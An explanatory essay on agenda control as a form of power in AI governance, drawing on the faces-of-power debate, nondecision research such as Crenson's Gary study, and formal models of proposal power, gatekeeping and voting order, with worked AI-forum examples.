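# Agenda control as a form of power in AI governance

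## Power over what gets discussed, and the bodies that discuss AI risk

Agenda control is power over which questions a body discusses and how they are framed. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which the UN (2026) had advertised as a place for "open, transparent, and inclusive discussions". The Global Network Initiative objected in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the Dialogue's framing excluded the question of whether AI works at all in development projects and obscured who profits from AI's spread.

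Complaints like this are common in AI governance, and they come from groups that agree on little else: people who fear a catastrophe, people who care most about current harms, arms controllers, and governments of poorer countries. Judging these complaints first requires an account of what power is and how someone could exercise it over an agenda.

### Two faces of power

Discussions of power usually start with *The Concept of Power* (1957), in which the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In his example, a man who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have kept right without him. A policeman does have power over the same drivers if he makes them turn at a junction where most of them usually go straight.

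Dahl measured A's power over an action of B's as the probability that B acts when A does something, minus the probability that B acts when A does not. In his example, a professor threatens to fail a student who doesn't read a certain book over the holidays. The chance that the student reads it is 1 in 100 without the threat and 99 in 100 with it, so the professor's power over this reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The number applies only to that action, and the same professor might have no power over how the student votes.

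The same subtraction can measure a convener's power over an agenda, which depends on what others can do when the convener leaves a question off. Suppose, for illustration, that a summit has a 0.90 probability of considering a question if the host puts it on the draft programme and a 0.05 probability if the host leaves it off. The host's power over whether the summit considers the question is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Now suppose every delegation gains a right of initiative, which lets it add a question without the host's permission, and the second probability rises to 0.60. The host's power falls to 0.30, even though the host behaves as before.

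In *Who Governs?* (1961), his study of New Haven, Connecticut, Dahl looked for power in decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. As the political scientist David Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl judged the most influential people to be those who successfully initiated proposals. These were different people in each area, and Dahl concluded that power in the city was spread among several groups.

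A year later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that anyone using this method would see only one of the two ways people exercise power. They accepted that people exercise power when they win open fights over decisions. But people also exercise it when they sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public view, so that no fight takes place and the body decides only safe questions. They observed that when someone does this very well, there is no particular decision to point to. One of their examples came from Dahl's own material, a citizens' commission in New Haven that neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this to mean that the commission was close to powerless. Bachrach and Baratz thought it could just as plausibly mean that the commission was so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would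 oppose. Both readings fit the same record, which is the persistent difficulty with claims about suppressed questions.

A nondecision is an act or practice that stops a demand for change before it comes up for a decision. Gatekeeping is the power to keep a question off the agenda. The mobilisation of bias is the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase for the rules and habits that let some conflicts into politics and keep others out, often without anyone having to act at the time.

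Baldwin rejects the common textbook account, in which Dahl's definition was too narrow and his critics widened it, and judging by the texts he seems to be right. The 1962 article never cites Dahl's 1957 article. It criticizes only one of the six measures used in *Who Governs?*, the ability to start proposals or veto them. Even Steven Lukes, who in 1974 added a "third face" (power over what people want), later granted that the 1957 concept covers all three faces, though he thought it too broad to guide research. Agenda control is therefore ordinary power exercised at an earlier stage, and it can be tested in the ordinary way, by asking whether the body would have considered the question if the convener had behaved differently.

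Dahl's definition of power leaves open whether it must cause harm, and scholars dispute whether it requires intention. His 1957 measure did not depend on the intentions of the person exercising power, so a host who forgets a topic could score as high as one who deliberately leaves it out. Baldwin takes the word "get" in the definition to imply purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. Lukes at first held that power must by definition damage the interests of the person subject to it, but in 2005 he dropped that claim and accepted seat belts, teaching and parenting as counterexamples. A chair who limits a two-day meeting to five topics is exercising power over the agenda and may well be helping everyone there.

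### The wide list and the short list

Cobb and Elder (1971), in *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, distinguished two kinds of agenda. The systemic agenda is the general set of controversies that people in a political community regard as legitimate and worth attention. It is broad and vague, and no one owns it. An institutional agenda is the shorter list of concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for serious consideration, such as a court's docket. Agenda control is control over what somebody writes on an institutional agenda, including the form in which each question appears there.

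A topic can be widely discussed in newspapers and on conference panels without being seriously considered by the people who could act on it. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for the United States and China to slow AI development. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts did not expect the two presidents to agree to this when they met the following week, and that both seemed uninterested. The two executives, among the best placed in the industry, could get a slowdown discussed publicly, but the two governments decided whether it became a serious item at the meeting.

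Cobb and Elder gave two reasons why short lists leave so much out. Every organisation has limited attention, so it has to omit some topics no matter who is in charge. Every organisation also favours some kinds of conflict over others, which Schattschneider called the mobilisation of bias. Because limited attention alone would produce omissions, a topic's absence by itself proves very little about bias.

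Cobb and Elder also expected decision makers' short lists of issues to lag behind the wider list of public concerns, because decision makers give priority to old items. Medical care, for example, kept coming back to the US Congress through the 1950s and early 1960s until a law passed. They thought the lag would be worst in times of depression, war or technological change, and AI is a clear case of technological change. If a body's founders settled its remit (the subjects it may consider) two years ago, that remit is older than most of the AI systems its members now have to discuss.

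An item also needs a sponsor among decision makers, whom Cobb and Elder called "the ultimate guardians of the formal agenda." Cobb and Elder noted that decision makers trade, each agreeing to consider the other's dispute in return for a hearing on their own. A group may get a better hearing than others because a decision maker owes it something or belongs to it, the public holds it in high esteem, it has more resources, or it is too important to the economy to ignore. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, have the resources and are increasingly important to the economy.

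Groups also differ in which AI issues they put first. Before the Geneva dialogue, interested parties sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own AI skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. Whichever of the two the organisers favoured, someone could have accused them of giving lower priority to the issue people really cared about.

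### What a convener controls

A convener, such as a host government, a committee chair or a company's policy team, calls a meeting and draws up its programme. Conveners can control topics, wording, participants, and order or timing. A complaint about exclusion is much easier to check when it specifies which of these controls the convener used.

Topics are the most visible part of an agenda. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo for governments, sets out three possible scopes for the international AI summits: the governance of advanced AI alone, advanced AI plus its benefits, or advanced AI plus wider issues such as misinformation in general. A topic missing from one meeting may have been left to another. UN member states discussed military AI at a separate exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*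 (Klare, 2026) describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

Control through wording is easier to miss, because a subject can be on the agenda in a form that leads away from the question somebody wanted to ask. Delegates who discuss how poorer countries can get more access to AI take it for granted that access is worth having, while a discussion of whether AI projects in those countries have worked does not. Either could appear on a programme as "AI and development". Much of the Global Network Initiative's complaint was about this kind of control. Concentration of power did come up in Geneva: the UN's scientific panel reported that the United States and China hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, as Tanner and colleagues note. But the Global Network Initiative found that the discussions lacked attention to the actors and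 institutional choices driving the harms.

Velasco and colleagues distinguish between participants who may attend and those who may help shape an agreement. Their own proposal shows why the entry criteria matter. They would give the summits a core track on the governance of advanced AI, for leading AI countries and the major companies, and another track on AI in the public interest, for a broader set of countries. The members of the core track would decide its agenda. The memo suggests sixteen possible members (fifteen countries and the European Union), none from Africa or Latin America. Under that plan, a Kenyan minister worried about catastrophic risk would probably be placed in the public-interest track. Velasco and colleagues argue that small groups reach concrete agreements more easily and that large ones lose focus. This is a serious argument for the design, but the design would also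 let a few governments choose the short list of safety issues.

The order and timing of sessions can affect a discussion even when they look like administrative details. The Geneva timetable, which eTrade for all published under *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gave governments two hours in the first morning's main debate, followed by one hour for the multi-stakeholder segment. Later that day, the sessions on AI's social and economic implications and on bridging AI divides ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. This may only reflect a shortage of time, but anyone who speaks after the ministers have left has a different audience.

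These powers are partly interchangeable. A convener who cannot remove a topic from the agenda can soften its wording, invite nobody who would press it, or schedule it late on the last day. A right of initiative stops the convener from excluding a topic but does little to prevent these other tactics.

### Lobbying and the media

A company that asks committee members to vote against a clause on incident reporting is lobbying, because it is trying to influence a decision already before the committee. If the chair had kept the clause off the agenda, that would have been agenda control, and the committee would never have voted on it.

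Lobbyists also work earlier in the process, trying to get items onto the agenda or off it. They influence the gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper still decides. The distinction matters because a rule that restrains a chair may not affect a lobbyist. It blurs when a lobbyist sets up a new decision point and monopolises access to it, because the lobbyist is then a convener. Cobb and Elder quote the political scientist David Truman on groups that try to do this.

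Media agenda setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues the public thinks are important. It influences the wide list of issues under public discussion. Cobb and Elder thought coverage could also improve an issue's chances of formal consideration, and no doubt it can, but an editor cannot put an item on a standards committee's agenda.

### Who holds the pen

Five kinds of body do much of the collective talking about AI risk.

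| Kind of body | What it produces | Who formally sets its agenda | Does the output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International summits | Declarations, company commitments, commissioned scientific reports | The host government | No; commitments are voluntary |
| UN forums | Debates, chairs' summaries, recommendations, occasionally treaty texts | Member states, through a resolution or mandate; chairs arrange the programme | Only if states negotiate a treaty and join it |
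| Standards committees | Technical standards | Members, who vote on which projects to register as work items; the European Commission can also request standards | Not directly; under EU law, following a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally cited) gives a presumption of compliance |
| Company advisory boards | Advice and reviews, sometimes rulings | Usually the company, through the board's charter | Usually not; a charter can commit the company to accept certain decisions |
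| AI safety institutes (government bodies that test and study advanced AI) | Model tests, research, guidance | The government or parent department | Generally not; other authorities may act on the findings |

Several parties often share the work of setting an agenda. The Geneva dialogue's discussions followed four themes under a General Assembly resolution, and its two co-chairs then invited states and other participants to volunteer to co-chair the thematic discussions, Digital Watch reported in *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Companies also influence what the safety institutes examine. The US institute evaluates models before release under agreements with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so its programme depends partly on what those developers will let it see.

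Very little in the last column is binding, but people fight over these agendas partly because other bodies reuse the output. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments secured promises from companies to present risk-management frameworks in Paris the following year, and Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' commitments with providing a basis for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Questions that never got onto a summit programme lost that route into European regulation.

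The column on who sets the agenda covers only formal authority, which can hide who actually chose the topics. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president announces every new policy and whose top officials comply immediately. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president first. A host government that announces a summit's topics may likewise be announcing what someone else proposed.

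## How to tell a suppressed question from one nobody raised

The head of sales in Dahl's example leaves evidence of his influence, because he proposes policies that the president later announces. Someone who keeps a policy off the president's desk may leave none. An outsider sees only that the topic is missing from the agenda, just as it would be if nobody had thought of it. American political scientists spent the 1960s and early 1970s arguing over whether research could tell the two cases apart, mostly with evidence from city politics. Their argument applies to AI summits and committees with little change.

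### Five ways to stop a demand

A year after *Two Faces of Power*, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined nondecision-making as a situation in which dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision. A committee that debates an AI incident database and votes it down has decided not to act, which the paper treats as a separate case.

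Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, about race and poverty in Baltimore, redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts an open or latent challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Lukes (2005) recounts in *Power* that they thought this could happen before anyone voices a demand, while the demand is still private, on its way to the body that could act on it, or afterwards, when officials carry out a policy. Their 1963 definition could apply where nobody had done anything, but the 1970 one requires somebody to have made a choice, which gives an investigator something to look for.

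The book sorted nondecisions into four forms. Many writers also discuss anticipated reaction, including the political scientist Julia Jordan-Zachery in the encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making*. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Somebody physically stops people from making the demand | Police detain protesters who are on their way to hand a petition to summit delegates |
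| Threats and inducements | Somebody makes asking costly or silence rewarding | A developer hints that an AI safety institute will lose early access to its models if it tests for a certain risk; a ministry offers a critic a seat on its panel |
| Appeal to existing rules | A gatekeeper cites a norm, precedent or procedure | A chair rules that a proposed topic falls outside the committee's remit |
| Changing the rules | A gatekeeper raises a barrier or builds a new one | Several members propose a topic, and the secretariat then doubles the number of sponsors a new item needs |
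| Anticipated reaction | People who want the topic expect to lose, or to suffer for asking, and keep quiet | A small delegation drops a request because it expects the host to retaliate in trade talks |

Anticipated reaction is the hardest of these to investigate, because the gatekeeper need not do anything. Bachrach and Baratz took their example from Springdale, a small town studied by the sociologists Vidich and Bensman. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled its affairs by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. Nobody had ruled against them, but they realised that the town's leaders could and probably would.

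Fear of a reaction restrains people in charge as well. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that the village board in the Springdale study gave way to a residents' club whenever the club's members had gathered enough support, because the board wanted to avoid a rival slate of candidates. He also cited Seattle, where a researcher had identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, which would have banned compulsory union membership, but they were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal failed. A delegate's silence at an AI meeting might therefore be a sign of weakness, but it might also come from a powerful delegate who fears a reaction.

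### Bias and the shaping of wants

Some topics stay off an agenda even when nobody blocks them or is afraid to raise them. The mobilisation of bias can be enough to exclude them, and Schattschneider saw such a bias in every organisation. Bachrach and Baratz added that this bias regularly benefits some groups at the expense of others. They expected those who benefit to be a minority more often than not, but noted that opponents of the Vietnam War had run into a bias that benefited a clear majority.

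Suppose a technical committee accepts only questions that its members can turn into a measurable test. It will handle error rates well, but it will probably never discuss whether anyone should build the system. The engineers who started this practice may have had no view on that question.

Bachrach and Baratz required a grievance before they would count a question as suppressed. Where an investigator could find none, they presumed that people agreed with the way things were. Lukes objects that this rules out manipulated agreement by definition. He thinks power is most effective when it keeps people from forming a grievance at all, and he calls this the third face, or third dimension, of power.

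Lukes accepts that anyone who claims a question was suppressed must show what people would otherwise have thought or done, and how somebody prevented it. Evidence can come from how people act when pressure on them eases, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they see a chance to escape. In India, large numbers of Untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. Their conversions are evidence against some observers' view that the caste system rested on genuine consensus. Lukes grants that such evidence is never conclusive.

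In AI governance, a third-dimension claim might be that governments put capacity-building first because the companies selling AI taught them to want it. That could be true, but governments might also want AI skills and computers because these are useful, and we can't tell which from their ranking alone. Anyone making the claim would need evidence, for example that governments with similar needs but less exposure to the companies ranked their priorities differently.

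John Gaventa tried to study this kind of power in a poor coal-mining valley in parts of Kentucky and Tennessee. His 1980 book asked why people there put up with glaring inequality rather than rebelling. He found the answer in the history of corporate control over land and minerals, which had kept certain issues and voices out of politics and, at the extreme, led people to accept and even defend their situation. The political scientist James Scott objected in 1990 that Gaventa might have missed resistance that people hid from researchers as well as from elites. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, called this one of the most useful criticisms of the book and described community groups in the region that had fought destructive mining and unequal taxation for decades. Anyone who reads only a summit's official programme could make the same mistake, because people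 who wanted another topic may have asked for it elsewhere.

### Gary and East Chicago

Lukes cites Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) as an example of how to show that an issue was suppressed. Crenson asked why some American cities took up the issue of air pollution so much later than others. He showed that neither the level of pollution nor the social make-up of the population fully explained the difference. He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

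U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, and the city had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party when it passed its air pollution ordinance. Crenson concluded that for a long time U.S. Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep anyone in Gary from raising the issue. When activists did raise it, company executives would agree that air pollution was terrible but commit to nothing. One activist later thought that an open fight would have got something done. The issue finally emerged largely because the federal or state government might step in. Crenson argued that even then the company influenced the content of Gary's ordinance without taking any action on it.

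Because two cities can differ in many ways, Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to get less attention as an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and gives a party machine no specific favours to hand out. In cities where industry looked powerful, however, a strong party improved the issue's chances, since the party could use it to gain influence with industry. Crenson also found that issues crowd each other out. Where people were concerned about business and industrial development, they tended to ignore dirty air.

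The comparison with East Chicago is the best part of this argument, because without it Gary's thirteen extra years would show only that Gary was slow. The proposed mechanism is shakier. The two cities differed in both company dominance and party organisation, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each, and a company's reputation isn't a specific act that can be dated.

What Gary's residents wanted also matters. Lukes considers it obvious that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that clean air does not mean losing their jobs. People in the area had reason to worry about losing them. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) reports that Carl Weigand, an air pollution official who dealt with a smelting plant in nearby Hammond, said in 1969 that a company could sometimes stop pollution rules from being enforced just by calling a councilman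 and mentioning that it could move the operation. Calls like that from U.S. Steel in Gary would have suppressed the question by threat, but if residents had weighed smoke against wages and chosen wages, their silence would be much weaker evidence of suppression.

### The case against nondecisions

The critics were mostly pluralists, scholars who, like Dahl, studied actual decisions and found power spread among many groups. Nelson Polsby, whom Lukes quotes at length, observed that for every event that happens there are infinitely many alternatives that don't. For example, a city council that passes a parking bylaw has also not abolished parking or taxed bicycles. Polsby accepted that such an absence counts as suppressed if a significant number of people in the community wanted the outcome and did not get it. He rejected lists that outside observers draw up without regard to what residents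 want or do, because the observers' own opinions would then decide the findings.

Wolfinger worried mainly that nobody could refute the claim. If a theory predicts what poor residents will demand when left to themselves, and they demand something else or nothing, then either somebody exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. Wolfinger saw no way to decide between the two. He also thought much of the necessary data was unobtainable and the rest would not support sensible conclusions about who has power.

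He was especially critical of the 1970 definition, under which, he said, a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision "every time he wins". The Baltimore findings partly support him. Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They even counted a business association's warm support for racial integration, reasoning that it helped keep middle-class and militant black residents divided. If opposing a group and supporting it both count as suppressing its demands, it is hard to see what the city's leaders could have done that would not count.

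Wolfinger, who had observed New Haven's mayor at first hand, also argued that the citizens' commission never vetoed anything because the mayor had converted and co-opted its members. By the early 1960s, the commission had a reputation for doing what he wanted. This favours Dahl's reading over the suggestion that the mayor was afraid of the commission. It also shows that other evidence can sometimes settle a question the voting record leaves open.

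Richard Merelman, another critic, praised the pluralists for studying what people did and finding evidence. In a 1968 exchange with him, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that if everyone in a community held the same beliefs, no one could tell whether the consensus was false or genuine. That is a serious problem for applying Lukes's third dimension to a meeting where all the delegates seem content.

### Replies, and a partial truce

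Bachrach and Baratz admitted in 1963 that a nondecision is invisible, but said that an investigator can still find the latent issue and the rules and values that work against it. Lukes adds that the critics are wrong to conclude that something didn't happen because it is hard to show. He is right, but this doesn't help an accuser much, because the accusation is still unproven.

In *Comment* (1971), Frederick Frey divided the research into two steps. The investigator first uses theory or comparison to establish that people could have been expected to try to influence the matter, and then looks for whatever prevented them from trying. Comparison makes Polsby's objection that there are infinitely many nonevents much weaker, since very few of the things that didn't happen in Gary did happen in a similar neighboring city.

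In *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, Wolfinger (1971) credited Frey with rescuing the idea from its ideological setting, although he thought they both found Bachrach and Baratz's own procedures unsatisfactory. He also agreed that researchers who look only at open conflict miss many exercises of power. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about what evidence a claim of suppression should require.

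### Four tests

The exchange suggests four questions to put to anyone who says that a topic was shut out.

1. Did someone ask for the topic? Polsby's acceptable answer and Bachrach and Baratz's insistence on a grievance both lead here. The request needn't have been public. A written submission, a deleted line in an early draft or a delegate's private message would do, if it came before the agenda closed. Where people say they were too afraid to ask, there should be some independent sign of it, such as a warning they received or the treatment of somebody who asked earlier.

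2. Did an identifiable act or rule keep it out? This is the mechanism that Lukes and Frey both demand. A rule counts even if its drafters never thought of the topic, so the test can catch some of Schattschneider's bias. A general atmosphere does not count.

3. Who gained? A complaint passes if some group gained something specific from the omission and was in a position to affect it. This is the weakest of the tests, because somebody gains from almost any omission, and the Baltimore study shows how easily a determined observer can find a beneficiary. It does help to separate suppression from an ordinary shortage of time.

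4. Would the outcome probably have differed, or did another body take the topic up? Dahl's subtraction gives the effect of the act or rule on the chance that the body considers the question. After that comes the chance that discussion would have changed what the body produced, which formal models of voting and proposals can help to estimate. If another body with similar authority dealt with the question, the exclusion probably cost little.

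Lukes distinguishes between doing enough to produce a result and making a difference to it, which complicates the test of outcomes. When two people each do enough to produce the result, neither makes a difference alone. If a host drops a topic that two governments with vetoes would also have blocked, the host has used power in one sense but changed nothing. A complaint against the host alone would therefore fail the test, though one against all three might pass.

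Some real suppression will fail these strict tests. Gary is a doubtful case. Activists asked, at least in the later years, U.S. Steel avoided costs, and East Chicago suggests that things could have gone differently, but the company's nods and silences are hard to count as an identifiable act. A Lukes-style case, in which somebody has shaped people's wants so well that they never ask, will nearly always fail the first test. When a case fails, nobody has shown suppression, but it may still have taken place. An exclusion that passes the tests may still be justified, since a gatekeeper can have good reasons for keeping a topic out.

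### One topic, two records

Imagine a yearly forum of thirty governments that adopts common guidelines on AI. In March, seven of them ask in writing for a session on whether developers should report serious incidents involving models they use only internally. The secretariat puts the session on its draft programme. In May the host, home to the largest developer in the group, persuades the steering committee to require its members' unanimous consent for every new item, including those already in the draft. The host then objects to the session, and it is dropped. The host says the programme was full, but in June it adds a session on AI and tourism.

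Seven governments asked for the topic, and the minutes record both the new rule and the objection. The host's developer gained by avoiding a discussion that might have led to a reporting duty, and the host could protect it. For the last test, suppose that 18 of the 20 items with at least five sponsors reached the final programme over the previous four years. The chance of a session would then be about 0.90 under the old rule and 0 under the new rule once the host has objected, a difference of about 0.90.

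Suppose also that 12 of those 18 items led to a guideline. The chance of getting a guideline on incident reporting was then roughly 0.90 × 12/18 = 0.60. The true figure is probably lower because this topic was more controversial than most, but losing even a 30% chance would matter. No other body was working on the question, so the complaint passes all four tests.

In a contrasting hypothetical on the same topic, the forum invites proposals for ten weeks, but nobody mentions incident reporting and it appears in no draft. After the meeting, a campaign group publishes a report accusing the host of silencing the issue. Its staff say they never submitted a proposal because they assumed the host would refuse, but they can't point to a warning or to anyone who had suffered for asking. In the previous two years, the forum had accepted three topics that the host openly disliked, including one from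 a smaller group. Two months before the meeting, a network of national regulators with powers the forum lacks had begun drafting a duty to report incidents.

The developers gained from the forum's silence, but they would have gained just as much if everybody had forgotten the topic. Nobody asked to discuss it, no act or rule kept it out, and regulators with more authority were already dealing with it. The complaint therefore fails, though the topic is no less important. The verdict could change if a delegate produced a draft request from April and an e-mail from the host's foreign ministry advising her not to send it.

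## How control of proposals changes outcomes

The effect of excluding a question depends partly on what the body would have decided if it had considered it. Economists and political scientists have modeled this formally since the 1970s, and the simplest models use only a number line.

Suppose a body is choosing how strict its guidance for AI developers should be, from 0 (no duties) to 10 (no new model without a government licence). Each member has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The default outcome is the level that stays in place if the body agrees on nothing. The numbers are invented to illustrate published results.

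### Take it or leave it

Proposal power is the power to write the text that others can only accept, reject or amend. It is strongest when nobody can amend. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out what an official with this power can get, such as a school superintendent who writes a budget that local voters approve or reject in a referendum. The superintendent wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters will accept. If they vote no, spending reverts to a level fixed by law.

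The same reasoning applies to an AI committee whose chair, like the superintendent, controls the proposal. Suppose the chair wants 10, the default is 2, the median member wants 5, and the committee decides by majority. A draft at 8 is as far from the median member's preference as the default is. Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, so the median member supports 8, as does everyone who wants more than 5, and the draft passes. Without that assumption, the chair could still pass a draft at 7.9. If members could propose rival drafts, somebody would propose 5, and it would beat any other draft. Control of the text therefore moves the outcome from 5 to 8, which is 3 points closer to what the chair wants.

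With a default of 4, the deciding member accepts nothing above 6. In general, the strictest draft that passes is twice the deciding member's favourite minus the default. Here the favourite is 5, so the limit is 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 with a default of 2, and 2 × 5 − 4 = 6 with a default of 4. The formula holds while the default is below the deciding member's favourite and the chair wants a draft at least as strict as the limit.

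| Default | What the chair gets | Distance from the deciding member's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 (no stricter draft can pass) | 2 |

Below 5, the chair gains a point for every point the default worsens for the deciding member. Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because a "no" vote then leaves the schools with some money. They had a similar concern about a proposal in the US Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but an agency whose work most legislators value could gain from the threat of losing all its funding.

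Expiry dates on AI commitments raise the same problem. If last year's summit commitments amount to 4, this year's drafter can get a text at 6 adopted as long as they stay in force until governments replace them. If they lapse and the default drops to 2, the drafter can get 8. A delegation that wants a moderate text should probably resist the lapse, even if it never liked the commitments much.

In the model, the chair has perfect information. A real chair might think that the deciding member wants 5 when the true figure is 4.5, and so propose 8. That member accepts nothing above 7, so the proposal fails and the outcome stays at 2. Because of this risk, a chair who is unsure what the member wants has reason to ask for less.

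Amendments weaken the chair more. If any member can move to replace 8 with 5, the amendment wins and the chair loses the advantage. But the right to amend helps little if delegates first see the draft on the last night of a summit and have no time to consult their governments.

Who handles the text last also matters. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987), Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast attribute much of the power of US congressional committees to the end of the legislative process. A majority can rewrite a committee's bill on the floor, but committee members get another chance to adjust it when a conference reconciles the House and Senate versions. Co-chairs who write the summary of a UN dialogue after the delegates have spoken have a similar opportunity.

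### Keeping the question closed

A gatekeeper with no power over a proposal's text can still keep a question from being decided, and many nondecisions arise this way. In the early 1980s, Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay modelled committees that decide whether to let a question through, including the case in which the full body can then amend it freely. Suppose that, on a policy scale, the gatekeeper wants 2, the default is 3 and an open debate would end at 5. Opening the question would move the outcome from 1 point away from the gatekeeper's favourite to 3 points away. So the gatekeeper keeps it closed, and the majority that would prefer 5 to 3 never gets to vote on it.

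The same gatekeeper would keep the question closed at any default from 0 to 5. Above 5, the gatekeeper would open the question, because debate would then make the rules looser. If the default were 8, debate would bring the outcome down to 5. A gatekeeper who could also write a take-it-or-leave-it draft would get 2 instead, since 2 and 8 are equally far from the 5 that the deciding member wants. Gatekeeping alone can only preserve the default, so it is most useful to people who are already fairly comfortable with the default.

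Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins applied this idea to the US House of Representatives. Smith, Roberts and Vander Wielen (2012), in *Setting the Agenda*, summarise their view that the majority party behaves as a cartel, whose members give committee chairs, the speaker and the Rules Committee special powers over the agenda. If using these powers had no drawbacks, the majority party would never be "rolled", meaning that no bill would pass against the wishes of most of its members. But Cox and McCubbins (2012) acknowledge in *The Costs of Agenda Control* that there are drawbacks. For example, when a president from the other party pushes a bill, the majority may face intense public pressure to take it up.

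American state legislatures provide good evidence that agenda control changes results. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010), in *Party Power or Preferences?*, found two situations in which control over the agenda varied while legislators' preferences stayed the same. Majority parties used that control to screen out bills that would have split their own members and to give more floor time to bills that divided them from the minority. A change of opinion can't explain this pattern. However, state legislatures have organised parties and binding votes, which a summit host lacks.

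Ordinary members have similar motives. In the model in *A Shut Mouth Catches No Flies*, every voter wants votes on the issues their side would win and prefers to avoid votes on the others. A delegation that calls a topic premature may be doing so because it expects to lose the vote.

Gatekeeping is common in these models, but Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, surveyed governmental institutions and concluded that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent. They also showed that an ordinary veto is a better arrangement. For example, suppose that the gatekeeper wants 4, the default is 3 and an open debate would end at 6. The gatekeeper keeps the question closed, because 3 is closer to 4 than 6 is. If it had a veto over the final text instead, the others could offer it 4.5, and everyone who wants 4 or more would be better off than at 3.

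Gatekeeping in an AI forum is more likely to occur through the way a secretariat compiles the draft programme or a chair interprets the remit than through a rule that lets the host exclude topics at will.

### The order of votes

A chair can also influence a decision without excluding any option. Suppose a forum has one free session and three candidate topics: model testing (A), incident reporting (B) and capacity-building (C). Three blocs of equal size rank them as follows.

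- The first bloc prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three blocs prefer topic A to topic B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no topic beats both of the others. Suppose the chair holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining topic in the second. If the blocs vote according to their preferences, the chair can make any topic win by leaving it out of the first vote.

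| First vote | Second vote | Winner if blocs vote sincerely | Winner if blocs think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| A against C | Winner against B | B | A |

Sincere voters choose whichever of the two topics they like better in each vote, and the topic that enters last wins. Strategic voters look ahead to later votes. In the first row, the first bloc can see that A would beat B and then lose to C, the topic it likes least. It therefore votes for B, which goes on to beat C. The chair can still get any of the three topics chosen, but has to know whether the voters are sincere or strategic.

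Charles Plott and Michael Levine used the agenda to steer their flying club's choice of a fleet of aircraft. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting views. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine divided the decision into a series of votes on features of the fleet, arranged to lead to the one they wanted, and the club chose it.

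Because the result of one meeting could have been luck, Plott and Levine also ran laboratory committees. They set participants' preferences in advance by paying them according to which option the group picked. Most of the committees chose the option their agenda was designed to produce. Plott and Levine wrote that the agenda alone could control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

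McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority votes on packages that cover at least two issues, such as how strict the rules are and how much help poorer countries get. In such decisions there is almost never a package that survives a majority vote against every other. McKelvey proved that, when there isn't one, a chain of majority votes can lead from any package to any other, so a chair who chooses which packages are put to a vote could start at the default and finish at any package. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this to almost any pattern of preferences and showed that the chain could even end at a package that everybody likes less than some alternative.

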